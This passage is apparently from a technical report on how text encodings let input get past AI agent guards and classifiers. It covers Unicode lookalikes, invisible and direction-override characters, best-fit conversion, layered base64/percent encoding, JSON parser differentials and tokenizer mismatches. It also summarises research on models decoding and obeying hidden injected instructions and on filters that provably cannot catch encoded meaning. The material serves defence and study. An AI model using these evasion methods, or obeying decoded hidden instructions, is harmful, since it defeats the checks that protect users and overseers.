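*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that clearly shows the difference between normalization and a confusables table. The experiment tested a classifier that labels text as written by a person or by an AI, whereas an agent guard judges what an action would do.

The researchers took AI-written English samples, all of which the classifier had detected, and replaced a fifth of the characters with identical-looking ones from other scripts. The classifier then missed 41% of the samples. Converting the altered text to NFKC first left the figure at 41%, as expected, because compatibility equivalence doesn't cover lookalikes from different scripts. They next used a lookup table to turn common confusables back into Latin letters before the classifier read the text, and the share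 of missed samples fell to 2%.

The 41% figure is weak evidence of how often lookalikes would get past an agent's guard. The experiment tested one classifier on English text only, and that classifier was unreliable even on unaltered text, since at its default setting it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as AI-written. A guard built on another model might be more or less affected, depending partly on whether its training text was normalized. The NFKC result applies more widely, because NFKC leaves these letters unchanged whatever program reads them afterwards.

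The drop to 2% depends on how well the lookup table covered the characters the researchers substituted. An attacker who knows the table could look for characters outside it. Creanga and Dinu also replaced letters outright, which the Consortium advises against for identifiers. The replacement did no harm here because only the classifier read the result and all the text was English. In a Russian document, the same table would leave most words with a mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters.

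### Characters that do not show

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes several invisible characters that affect the text around them. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in Thai and Khmer because they do not put visible spaces between words. A zero-width joiner signals that two letters should be joined more closely, and a zero-width non-joiner prevents them from joining. Variation selectors specify which version of the preceding character to display, such as the plain or coloured form of an emoji. Tag characters are now used mainly to spell out certain flag emoji.

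None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes these invisible characters. If one is inside a word, a rule matcher compares a longer string than the one a person sees, and the match fails. With a deny list, this failure is an over-allow. A language model may also understand a message hidden in invisible characters, which ordinary programs would ignore. The skeleton algorithm deletes these characters in its second step, so it can still match the altered word to the original, but it does not report the deletion.

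Direction-control characters can deceive the person at the approval prompt. Software that displays mixed Hebrew and English normally works out the display order from the letters, but these characters can override that order. After a right-to-left override, the stored word "stop" appears as "pots". The person approves "pots", but the tool receives the override character followed by "stop".

Until recently, the standard's general advice was for software to leave out invisible characters that it did not support, so that a document would still look right on an older computer. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed an exception for misplaced characters. Outside groups had been planning to use variation selectors to carry hidden metadata in plain text, relying on the fact that software would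 ignore them. The proposal defines when an invisible character is misplaced:

- a variation selector is misplaced if it does not directly follow a character that it could modify;
- a tag character is misplaced outside a valid emoji sequence;
- an invisible character that repeats the one before it is almost always misplaced, except in a sequence of tags.

Software should then display the character as a missing glyph, typically an empty box, rather than obey or ignore it. Version 18.0 came out on September 16, 2026, with clearer rules for variation selectors and advice to make misuse visible. One reason given in the announcement, which is on the same blog page as the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), is that attackers can use sequences of these selectors against AI applications. Software makers still have to act on this advice, and it concerns displays, which a rule matcher doesn't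 have. However, Freytag and colleagues wanted criteria that a program can test easily, so a guard can apply them directly to the text.

The security standard's rules for email addresses are a good model for a guard because they differ by field. They permit no formatting characters in the part before the @ sign, which identifies the mailbox. In the quoted name that accompanies the address, they permit emoji, mixed scripts and three simple direction marks, but no controls whose effect continues through the text that follows. Similarly, a guard could refuse every invisible character in a path, program name or web address, but only misplaced ones in message text.

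Refusing input is usually better than silently deleting part of it, because deletion can leave behind a forbidden word, as with the filter that deleted "cat". In approval prompts, showing a visible code such as "[U+200B]" in place of each invisible character lets the person judge what is there. The Unicode Consortium also suggests enclosing each part of an address in direction isolates, which stop one part from changing the displayed order of another. Isolates would also suit a prompt that shows a command next to its description.

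### The cost to names, languages and emoji

The simplest rule would accept only printable ASCII. This removes almost the whole problem, apart from pairs such as 1 and l, and has no drawback for internal job identifiers. But it also rejects filenames that contain names such as José. If the guard strips the accents instead, it cannot distinguish a customer named Müller from one named Muller.

Banning joiners and non-joiners does more damage. In Persian, the same six letters mean "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the first word of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala doesn't display properly without its joiner. Many emoji are made of several others connected by joiners. Without the joiner, the emoji for a woman astronaut becomes a woman followed by a rocket.

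Since version 15.0, the standard's default profile for identifiers excludes both joiners. Systems that need them can allow them only where they would normally change how the text looks, for example where a non-joiner separates two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. The Unicode Consortium expects the extra checks to take little time, because joiners are rare. It also concedes that the rules are imperfect. Tamil uses a joiner in only one case, but the rules allow other Tamil sequences, most of which look the same with or without it.

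Tests for lookalikes raise false alarms, particularly between Latin and Cyrillic, which share many letter shapes. A guard that flagged every word with a possible Cyrillic double would flag "scope" and "circle" in ordinary English text. The Unicode Consortium recommends considering context, since the Latin "circle" is unremarkable before .com but more suspicious before a Russian domain ending. Even then, a mismatch is only a hint, because many legitimate addresses combine scripts, as do brand names such as Toys-Я-Us.

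Some false alarms come from the design of the table. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the algorithm has to treat A and C as confusable, even if no one would mix them up. It also equates the dotted i with the dotless ı, because the two look the same under an accent. In Turkish these are separate letters, so "kir" (dirt) and "kır" (countryside) are different words. The Consortium accepts such false alarms because a finer measure of similarity would need better data and much more computation.

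An agent can avoid most of these problems if its tools separate names from content. A file-writing tool with separate fields for the path and the text can apply a strict character rule to the path and a permissive one to the text. A shell command puts both in a single string, and a guard that applies the strict rule to the whole string will block a code commit whose message is in Persian.

### Conversions after the check

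A guard can apply all these rules correctly and still approve the wrong string if a later program changes the characters. Older software often uses a set of only 256 characters, so Unicode text has to be converted for it. Many Unicode characters have no counterpart in the smaller set, and some converters replace them with the nearest available character, a practice called best-fit mapping.

Suppose a rule forbids the agent to write in the folder `Tokyo`, and the agent asks to write in `Tōkyō`. The guard correctly treats these as different names and approves the request. The tool then passes the name through an old Windows interface whose Western European character set has no ō. Best-fit mapping replaces each ō with a plain o, so the agent writes in `Tokyo`. Neither NFKC nor the skeleton would have prevented this, because both keep the macron over the letter.

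The substitute can have an unrelated meaning. In some of these character sets, Windows converts the infinity sign to the digit 8. It converts other characters to punctuation that has a special function in file names or commands, so a string that was a single harmless argument when the guard read it can have a different structure when the program receives it. Ullrich's warning about unintended conversion on the way into a database describes the same kind of fault.

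The most reliable fix is to use Unicode all the way to the operating system, so that nothing needs converting. Where an old component makes this impossible, the developer can switch off best-fit mapping, an option that the Windows conversion function provides, and treat any character without an exact counterpart as an error. The guard can also test for a lossless conversion. Let $C$ convert a string to the smaller character set and let $R$ convert it back. The guard accepts $s$ only if

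$$R(C(s))=s.$$

`Tōkyō` comes back as `Tokyo`, so the guard refuses it. The test works only if $C$ is the conversion that the tool uses, with the same character set and settings. If the guard cannot run that conversion, it can restrict the field to ASCII, which nearly all older character sets in common use represent the same way.

### Which defence covers which class

"Yes" in this table means that the defence handles the class by itself. The defence in the last column is to check the text after its final conversion, or to reject any text that the conversion would change.

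| Class | NFC or NFD | NFKC or NFKD | Skeleton comparison | Rule for invisible characters | Check on conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented letters stored in two ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ligatures, superscripts and similar variants | No | Yes | Only those in the confusables table | No | No |
| Lookalikes from different scripts | No | No | Only those in the confusables table, and only against a known name | No | No |
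| Invisible and direction-control characters | No | No | Partly: matches a known name but does not report the character | Yes | No |
| Best-fit substitutions | No | No | No | No | Yes |

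## Layered encodings and models that can decode them

Comparing characters works only if the guard has the same characters that the receiver will act on. Text is often encoded, meaning that it is written with other characters to fit a particular format. A guard can apply the same fixed set of decoders as a tool, but it has no fixed list of the encodings that an agent's model can decode.

### Four encodings and a greeting

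Each common encoding has its own decoder.

- *JSON escapes.* JSON allows a program to write any character as a backslash, the letter u and four hexadecimal digits (two such groups for rarer characters), so `\u0048` is an H. The JSON parser turns it back.
- *HTML entities.* Web pages write `&amp;` for an ampersand and can write any character by number, so `&#72;` is also an H. The browser or another HTML parser decodes them.
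- *Percent-encoding.* Web addresses use the percent escapes that IIS decoded at the wrong time. The web server or a library decodes them.
- *Base64.* This encoding takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. Email programs use it for attachments, and developers use it to put images inside JSON.

The first three encodings usually leave ordinary letters unchanged, but base64 encodes every character. The same word also encodes differently depending on where it starts within base64's three-byte groups, so adding one encoded spelling to a rule matcher's list will not catch every occurrence.

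Suppose an agent opens a web address with a field that must contain "Hello" in base64. Base64 pads "Hello" with an equals sign, which has a special function in web addresses, so the agent percent-encodes the sign.

| Stage | Text | Would a search for "Hello" match? |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's tool call | `SGVsbG8%3D` | No |
| After the web server's percent-decoding | `SGVsbG8=` | No |
| After the application's base64 decoding | `Hello` | Yes |

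A guard that undoes only the percent-encoding still misses the greeting. But if the application only stored the field as an identifier, its value would simply be the string `SGVsbG8=`, and a guard that found a greeting there would be wrong. The text alone doesn't show whether it should be decoded, because ordinary words can also be valid base64. The name `Mark`, for example, decodes to three bytes that spell nothing.

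### Three decoding policies

*Decoding exactly as the receiver does* is the right policy for a tool with known decoders. The general standard for web addresses, *RFC 3986* (Berners-Lee, 2005), forbids decoding the same string more than once, which is what IIS did. *are there lots of URLs that have non-UTF-8 percent-encoded octets in them?* (2008), a message on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, points out that only the server has the information about what to decode and how often. That is a problem for an agent's guard, because its developers know which tool fetches a page but usually not what software is at the other end. The policy also fails if an update adds a decoding step to the tool and nobody changes the guard.

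The guard applies a decoder $D$ repeatedly until it reaches a fixed point, a string $x$ for which $D(x)=x$. Percent-decoding always reaches one, because each replacement shortens the string. Base64 decoding has no non-empty fixed point, because the decoder shortens every non-empty string it accepts. It stops only when the result is no longer valid base64, so the plain word `Mark`, which is also valid base64, gets decoded into meaningless bytes.

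Repeated decoding can also corrupt data. The Windows folder `C:\notes` appears in JSON as `"C:\\notes"`, because JSON escapes a backslash with a second one. Decoding once gives the correct name. If a program decodes JSON escapes again, it reads `\n` as a line break, and the name becomes "C:" on one line and "otes" on the next. Similarly, in a lesson about encoding, an extra decoding would change an instruction to type `&lt;` into an instruction to type `<`.

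A guard can avoid both problems by decoding copies and checking every layer. If $P$ is the set of texts the policy permits and $m$ is the largest number of layers the guard will undo, it approves $s$ only if

$$D^i(s)\in P\quad\text{for every } i=0,1,\dots,m.$$

If the receiver decodes $k\le m$ times, the guard has checked the text the receiver acts on and does not need to know $k$. If anything is left to decode after $m$ passes, the guard should refuse or escalate, since an attacker could add layers just to exceed the limit. The method raises false alarms about text that no receiver would have decoded. It also suits deny rules better than allow rules. For example, an allow list that contains only `Hello` would reject the greeting in the table at its outermost layer.

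A guard can reject input that contains unexpected encoding. This works well for fields with a narrow format, such as a recipient's name or a date, but it blocks legitimate work in fields that hold images, certificates or source code. The guard also has to recognize an encoding before it can reject it. A percent escape is easy to detect, but a test for base64 has to rely on clues such as length and an unusual mix of letters, which also occur in random identifiers and passwords.

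### Duplicate keys in structured arguments

After the guard has decoded every string correctly, it may still assign a value to the wrong argument. A JSON object is a set of names (often called keys) with values. Consider this one:

`{"greeting": "Hello", "greeting": "Goodbye"}`

Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the current standard, recommends unique names within an object but does not require them. Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when it receives repeated names. Many programs keep only the last value, others report an error, and some return every pair. Even in a format this simple, a guard and a tool can therefore read the same input differently, which is called a parser differential. If a name appears first with the value "Hello" and then with "Goodbye", a guard that keeps the first value approves "Hello", and a tool that keeps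 the last sends "Goodbye".

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, defines exact field names. *CVE-2026-27896*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that MCP's library for the Go programming language ignored capitalization in those names because Go's standard JSON parser does. A program that inspected messages before they reached the library, and expected the exact names, could have missed a field that the library accepted.

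The developers switched to another parser in version 1.3.1, which fixed this but introduced a related fault. According to Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj*, the new parser treated certain names with an extra character as identical to the plain names. If a message contained both, the parser used the last one, and policy layers that looked for exact names might have failed to filter it. Both entries describe possible consequences and report no attacks. The second flaw shows why a new parser needs to be compared with every guard in front of it.

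A guard and a tool can also read the same number differently. Many programs store JSON numbers in a 64-bit format that can represent every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}-1$, about nine quadrillion. A guard that keeps all the digits would check order 9007199254740993, while a tool that uses this format would cancel order 9007199254740992. Long identifiers are therefore safer as strings.

### A canonical form for JSON

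*RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which gives each piece of JSON data a single written form. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard. The scheme is mainly for digital signatures, which fail if even one byte changes. It works in four steps.

1. Parse the data and stop with an error if it contains duplicate names, text that is not valid Unicode, or numbers that do not fit the 64-bit format.
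2. Write each value in a fixed way, without spaces between the parts. For example, 2.0 becomes 2, and characters that need no escape lose it.
3. Sort the names in every object, including nested ones, but leave the order of lists alone.
4. Encode the result as UTF-8.

The object `{ "to": "Ana", "greeting": "\u0048ello", "copies": 2.0 }` becomes `{"copies":2,"greeting":"Hello","to":"Ana"}`. Any other valid spelling of the same data gives the same bytes.

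These bytes are most useful if the guard sends them to the tool. Step 1 is easy to get wrong, because an ordinary parser may silently discard a duplicate name before the canonicalizer runs. This does no harm if the tool receives only the canonical text, but if the guard checks a canonical copy and forwards the original, the tool's parser may use the value that the guard's parser discarded. Forwarding the canonical text also removes non-standard features, because the JSON standard lets parsers accept extensions but requires programs that write JSON to follow the grammar strictly.

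The scheme does not interpret the contents of strings. It keeps the two Unicode spellings of "café" distinct, as Rundgren and colleagues require, and leaves a base64 message or a shell command in a field unchanged.

### When the receiver is a language model

An agent's model reads web pages, emails and tool results before the agent acts, and many systems put a guard in front of the model to search that material for planted instructions. Unlike the receivers discussed so far, which were programs with a fixed set of decoders, the model isn't limited to a list of formats. It has learned from text that includes base64, HTML, ciphers and many human languages, and it can sometimes read an encoding directly. It can also use an explanation in the surrounding conversation to decode a new format. If the model has a tool for running code, it can write a decoder and read the output.

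This undermines all three policies. The guard cannot decode as the receiver does, because the receiver's behaviour varies with the model and the conversation. Decoding to a fixed point handles only the encodings for which a developer included a decoder, and the guard can reject only encodings that it recognizes.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, March 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a code tool, on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without the tool, no model followed the instruction in more than 17% of its responses. With the tool, the rate rose for every model and reached 71% for one. These averages include prompts that told the model about the hidden text or how to decode it. When the models had the tool but no such hint, they followed the instruction 0 to 11% of the time.

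The lower range is more relevant to an attacker who controls only a web page or an email, and even 11% would matter for an agent that reads thousands of them. All five models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The mechanism will probably persist, because running a short program is more reliable than decoding long strings unaided.

Graves proposes removing suspicious invisible sequences before the text reaches the model, flagging code that decodes them, and training models not to obey instructions they have decoded. Some scripts and emoji need zero-width characters, so Graves recommends targeting only the patterns that hidden messages use. Flagging code can also catch legitimate work, since programmers convert character codes for many ordinary reasons.

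When a tool decodes text, the guard can check it again because the decoded version comes back as a tool result. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating this decoded text as untrusted until a new check has classified it. If the model decodes the text internally, the guard has no tool result to check.

### What one payment scanner covered

Few developers publish a list of the encodings their guard can handle. Louck, Dvir and Stulman include one in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026), for a scanner they built for AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol. In AP2, a shopping agent reads product descriptions written by merchants. The scanner searches those descriptions for instructions aimed at the agent, using text patterns and a measure of how similar each description is to harmless ones.

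| Result | Forms of text |
|---|---|
| Detected without a decoding step | Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes; zero-width characters; HTML entities; full-width Latin letters; prose in six other languages; code blocks; HTML and XML comments |
| Partly detected | Identifiers split across several fields, which the scanner would have to reassemble |
| Missed until a decoder runs first | Base64; percent-encoding |
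| Not tested | Compound encodings, such as compressed data inside base64 or two layers of percent-encoding |

The list gives a verdict for each form but no detection rates, so a form in the top row may still get through in other wordings. Developers can still use it to decide which decoders to add. For compound encodings, Louck and colleagues propose, but have not built, the layer-by-layer check described above, in which a set of decoders runs repeatedly until nothing changes, with a new scan at every level.

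Adding decoders cannot make this scanner miss something it used to catch, because each check returns pass, flag or block and the scanner uses the most severe result. For the same reason, more decoders cannot remove a false alarm, and they would give the scanner more text to wrongly flag or block. The scanner wrongly blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it blocked 12% of 50 deliberately varied harmless texts, including Hebrew store policies and programming documentation. With a sample of 50, the true rate for such texts could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

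### Why a filter cannot recognize every encoded meaning

A longer list of decoders would help, but two theoretical papers argue that no list can be complete.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads a model's output and blocks forbidden meanings. Suppose the filter has to keep the date of a surprise party secret, and two friends have agreed that "lovely weather" means "the party is on Friday". The filter has no reason to block a remark about the weather. Any sentence could mean the date in some private code, so the filter would have to block every sentence to be certain of blocking every hint.

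For the proof, suppose a filter that judges meaning permits some but not all strings up to a given length. Take equal numbers of forbidden and permitted strings, and let $g$ be a one-to-one mapping from the forbidden ones to the permitted ones. A user who knows $g$ asks the model to apply it. Each of the chosen permitted strings could now encode a forbidden string, so the filter would have to forbid it too, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to permit nothing.

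The argument assumes that the model can carry out any such mapping, that the user can reverse it but the filter has no access to it, and that an encoded forbidden text counts as forbidden. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which requires certainty about every possible code, so the theorem does not predict how often a real filter fails. Models also make mistakes with complicated mappings, although a code tool prevents most of these mistakes.

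The theorem applies only to filters that read just the output. A filter that also reads the user's request may find the instructions for $g$ there. For such filters, Glukhov and colleagues appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. They concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but note that malware detection is still hard in practice.

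Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do without the secret code. Their filter may know exactly how the encoding works but lacks the time to undo it. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set and slow to solve:

$$f(n,r)=r^{(2^t)} \bmod n.$$

Here $n$ is the product of two large primes. Without knowing the primes, a solver has to start from $r$ and take $t$ steps in a row, each time squaring the last result and keeping the remainder modulo $n$. Cryptographers believe that extra computers do not speed this up. Whoever chose the primes can shrink the exponent first and get the answer almost immediately. In the proof, the answer unlocks a message hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. A model that can run for $t$ steps can read the message, but a filter that runs for far fewer steps cannot distinguish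 the prompt from an innocent one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough for a harmful one to hide among them. It also applies to a model constructed for the proof, which looks for such puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed a theoretical edge case.

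That precedent is a reason for caution, but the theorem doesn't show that any deployed model has this weakness. It rules out an input filter that uses little compute and is guaranteed to work for every model. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but running one would take roughly as much compute as running a second model. A further theorem limits even output filters that are more powerful than the model, in cases where nobody can tell from the text alone whether acting on it will do harm.

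### Checking the action instead

Both arguments are about filters that judge text, but an agent's guard can also examine the tool call that follows. No matter how an instruction reached the model, the model has to express the resulting action in a form that the tool accepts. Unlike the model, a file tool or payment service uses a fixed set of decoders, so the guard needs to understand only the call.

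Glukhov and colleagues suggest assigning levels of trust to users, models, tools and data, and letting a tool accept instructions only from a source at its own level or higher. A model that has read an untrusted email could then not operate a sensitive tool, even if no one had decoded the email.

The main AP2 defence also checks the action. The shopping agent records each product and price when the merchant displays them, and the payment system accepts a cart only if its lines match that record, the quantity is within the user's request and the total adds up. Rewording or encoding the merchant's text does not affect these checks, which detected all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and rejected none of 68 legitimate ones.

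They cannot detect a bad choice among permitted actions. In another of the paper's attacks, the merchant falsely claims that the cheaper product is discontinued, and the agent buys a more expensive one at its displayed price. Because the cart is correct, Louck and colleagues have the agent ask the user before it picks the more expensive of two matching products. This exposed all 68 attacks in the test, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate premium purchases for which the user had set no budget. If the user sets a budget, the agent doesn't ask, so the user gets no warning about a needlessly expensive product within that budget.

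Checking actions also works less well when the tool accepts open-ended text. A shell command can contain its own decoder. An email can carry an encoded secret to someone who knows how to read it, as in the surprise-party example. The guard can still restrict who receives a message and which files the agent may read beforehand, since neither restriction depends on understanding the message.

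## How text encoding affects trained classifiers

Many text guards are trained classifiers. Before a classifier processes text, software splits the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. A change that a person would barely notice can alter those numbers, while the model that the guard protects may still interpret the text correctly.

### From bytes to a score

A classifier handles a message in five steps.

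1. *Decoding.* The guard's software turns the incoming bytes into characters, usually as UTF-8.
2. *Preprocessing.* It may then normalize the characters, change capitals to lowercase or remove extra spaces. Some guards skip this step.
3. *Tokenization.* A program known as a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary.
4. *Numbering.* The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary.
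5. *Scoring.* The model computes a score from the numbers, and the guard compares the score with a threshold.

Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, is designed to detect text meant to override an AI system's instructions. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, it takes a plain string and outputs only a label, "benign" or "malicious". Helper code can also show the score, which is 0.001 for "Hello, world!". Neither output shows how the tokenizer split the text.

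A toy tokenizer splits text at spaces, then works through each word from the left, repeatedly removing the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. The vocabulary includes "garden", "gar", "den" and single characters.

| Text | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| garden | garden | 210 |
| garden with a Cyrillic а | g, а, r, den | 7, 903, 18, 84 |
| garden with a zero-width space in the middle | gar, [U+200B], den | 57, 950, 84 |
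| gar den | gar, den | 57, 84 |

The first three look identical on a screen, and most people would take the fourth for a typo. But the classifier receives the number 210 only for the first. What it learned about 210 in training does not automatically apply to 57 and 84, although it may still identify the word from the surrounding text or from having been trained on broken words.

Removing invisible characters and converting lookalikes would restore the second and third rows to 210. Collapsing repeated spaces would not fix the fourth row, which has only a single space, and deleting every space would join separate words.

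*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much lookalike letters increase the number of tokens a text is split into in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three families of language model that developers often turn into classifiers. The number of tokens increased 3.4 times in BERT, 4.0 times in RoBERTa and 4.1 times in DeBERTa. None of the tokenizers produced the special token for unknown text, so a guard that relied on that token as a warning would have received no warning.

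### Why the classifier and the model can disagree

Let $N$ be the preprocessing and $t$ the tokenizer, with subscript $G$ for the guard classifier and $M$ for the model it protects. For the same input $s$, the classifier receives $t_G(N_G(s))$ and the model receives $t_M(N_M(s))$.

Two models can assign different token IDs to the same text because each vocabulary has its own numbering, and this is harmless in itself. Problems arise when one model keeps a distinction that the other loses. For example, the lowercase version of BERT removes accents before it tokenizes, so "résumé" and "resume" produce the same tokens. A model that keeps the accents can distinguish the document "résumé" from the verb "resume".

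Invisible characters can cause the classifier and the protected model to receive different text. If the guard removes the characters but the model still receives them, the classifier scores only the visible text, while the model may also decode a hidden message. If the guard keeps them but the application removes them before calling the model, the classifier receives broken words and the model receives an ordinary sentence.

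Developers cannot count on the tokenizer to clean the text. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes an audit of a tokenizer for Indian languages that can represent any string because it works on bytes. It handled 50 zero-width spaces without error, but it did not detect or remove invisible and direction-control characters. The same was true of every other byte-level tokenizer tested. According to the paper, the application is responsible for detecting and removing these characters.

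The classifier and the model may interpret identical tokens differently because they learned from different text and differ greatly in size. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 is built on a model with 86 million parameters, while the models it protects have billions. Schwarz argues that a guard should handle odd spellings about as well as the protected model does, so that it can assess whatever the model understands. A developer could get closer to this by using a model from the protected model's family as the guard, but each check would then need far more computing.

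### Parity tests and two views of the text

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz proposes defences including tokenizer parity tests, checks of both the raw and the canonical text, and a log of the characters that preprocessing drops. Schwarz reports no measurements of how well they work.

A parity test checks whether the guard and the model preserve the same distinctions. A developer can run one by converting each system's token numbers back into text and comparing the result with the input. The lowercase BERT would return "resume" for "résumé", while a byte-based tokenizer would keep the accents. Repeating this with a few hundred names, sentences and emoji produces a list of the characters that only one system keeps.

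Comparing how the classifier and the model it protects preprocess and tokenize text does not reveal mismatches in scoring. To test for these, the developer can give both models a harmless question in its ordinary form and in altered forms. If the protected model gives the same answer each time but the classifier's score changes sharply, the two models handle the altered text differently even though no characters were lost.

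A guard can score both the original text and a normalized copy. The original preserves evidence of hidden characters, and the copy restores broken words. If the guard blocks when either score is too high, a false alarm on either version blocks the input. When each version has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, so the developer should set the threshold based on the combined rate.

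The guard can also use the difference between the original and normalized text as a signal. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) mentions Sai Teja and colleagues' 2025 detector of AI-written text, which passes this difference to a classifier. The kind and position of a difference are more useful than its mere existence, which means little because normalization also changes curly quotation marks and fractions in ordinary writing. For instance, an invisible character inside an English word has few innocent explanations apart from careless copying.

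### Training on variations or removing them

A developer can train the classifier on altered text so that it learns to recognize broken words, or normalize each text before scoring so that the classifier receives intact words. Normalization is exact for the characters it covers and needs no retraining, but it leaves all other characters unchanged. Training may help with variations that the normalization rules don't cover, but it can also teach the classifier a bad shortcut, such as treating every unusual character as a sign of danger.

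Mady and colleagues compared these options in an experiment on detecting AI-written text. Like Creanga and Dinu's test, the experiment did not involve a guard's task. They trained a classifier based on the large version of DeBERTa on about 1.55 million English texts, half written by people and half by AI. About a third of the texts came from RAID, a benchmark that contains each text in its original form and with eleven kinds of alteration, from swapped letters to full paraphrases.

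The normalization pipeline has five steps:

1. replace Cyrillic, Greek and full-width lookalikes with Latin letters, using a hand-picked table;
2. convert curly quotation marks, dashes, fractions and similar symbols to ASCII;
3. apply NFKD, remove the combining marks (so that é becomes e), and recompose the text with NFC;
4. remove every character that Unicode classes as a format character, which includes zero-width spaces, joiners and direction marks;
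5. collapse repeated spaces.

The result is suitable only as a private copy for an English classifier, because steps 3 and 4 damage accented names and text in languages such as Persian.

The researchers trained the classifier with and without normalized training text, and tested each version with and without normalizing the input. They repeated all four combinations with an extra component using 30 hand-designed measures of style. The benchmark's organizers scored all eight combinations on 672,000 rows whose labels the researchers never received. This table gives the results without the extra component, at a threshold where the classifier wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts.

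| Training text | Text at scoring | AI texts detected | Detected among unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |

Training a classifier on normalized text and then using it to score raw text works poorly. In the experiment, normalization turned three kinds of altered text back into the originals, and deduplication then removed the resulting duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained. These alterations therefore appeared only in the test data. The classifier also had fewer training examples, so the experiment measures the combined effect of normalization and a smaller training set.

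Almost all the loss came from lookalike letters and zero-width spaces. The version trained on normalized text but run on raw text detected 11.05% of AI texts with lookalike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing text before both training and scoring raised both to 96.98%, the same rate as for unaltered text. Normalizing before scoring reduced detection by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points in nine of the twelve categories, including unaltered text.

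The order of the top three combinations is less certain. Each figure comes from a single training run, and when the researchers trained one configuration three times with different random starting points, the results spanned 10.68 points. A two-point gap could be chance, although normalization before scoring helped in all four comparisons. The gap of 14 points or more below the top three is harder to attribute to chance. The style measures lowered detection in every combination, by 0.14 to 7.07 points.

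Training on more altered text was a poor substitute for normalization. Training on the full RAID collection, with about six times as many altered examples, raised detection on RAID by 0.55 points but lowered it by 3.42 points on MAGE, a separate collection. Normalizing before scoring had almost no effect on collections without altered characters, where there was little to remove.

The pattern also appeared in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training for this task because it measures how probable the text is under an existing language model. Mady and colleagues measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one (0.5 is guessing). Normalization raised it from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for lookalikes, but barely changed it for the other ten categories. The two detectors work very differently,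 so the broken tokens are the likely cause, and a guard with a similar tokenizer would get the same broken tokens. Its score might not change by the same amount, though, because a guard depends more on what the text means and less on its style.

### Altering the harmless text too

Mady and colleagues set the 1% false-alarm rate on human-written text. Human-written text can also contain odd characters, for example when someone copies from a web page or a PDF, and a test that alters only the AI-written samples does not measure how detectors classify such text. Shill and Nandi altered both human-written and AI-written text from RAID and a second collection, DetectRL, and ran it through nine detectors.

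One simple detector scores a text by the average probability of its tokens. When only the AI texts contained zero-width spaces, its AUROC rose from 0.752 to a nearly perfect 0.996. When the human texts contained them too, its AUROC was 0.576, close to guessing, because the detector was responding to the spaces rather than to whether the text was AI-written. At a threshold that had flagged 1% of unaltered human documents, it flagged 98% of human documents with zero-width spaces on RAID and all 1,440 on DetectRL.

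A trained classifier based on RoBERTa failed the other way, flagging none of the altered texts, whether written by humans or AI. The same change can thus raise scores in one model and lower them in another. In a guard, raised scores block harmless messages and lowered scores let harmful ones through, and a developer can't tell which to expect without testing the model.

The researchers fixed both problems by removing the invisible characters. False alarms from the simple detector fell from 98.5% to 1.0%, and every detector returned to its normal performance. A guard that blocks whenever either the raw or the normalized text scores too high would keep the raw text's false alarms. It could instead score only the normalized copy and escalate suspicious hidden characters under a separate rule.

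A small table for reversing lookalike substitutions worked better than a large one. Shill and Nandi's own 47-entry table undid 61.8% of the substitutions. Unicode's full confusables table undid 98.0%, but detection was no better overall, and four of the nine detectors raised more false alarms on unaltered human text. The full table changed characters in 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the small one, because it merges characters that are distinct in ordinary English. The researchers recommend a table matched to the substitutions a developer expects, although an attacker can choose other substitutions.

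Replacing words with synonyms lowered one leading detector's catch rate from 74% to 30%. Normalization cannot reverse this change because the new words are ordinary words.

### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

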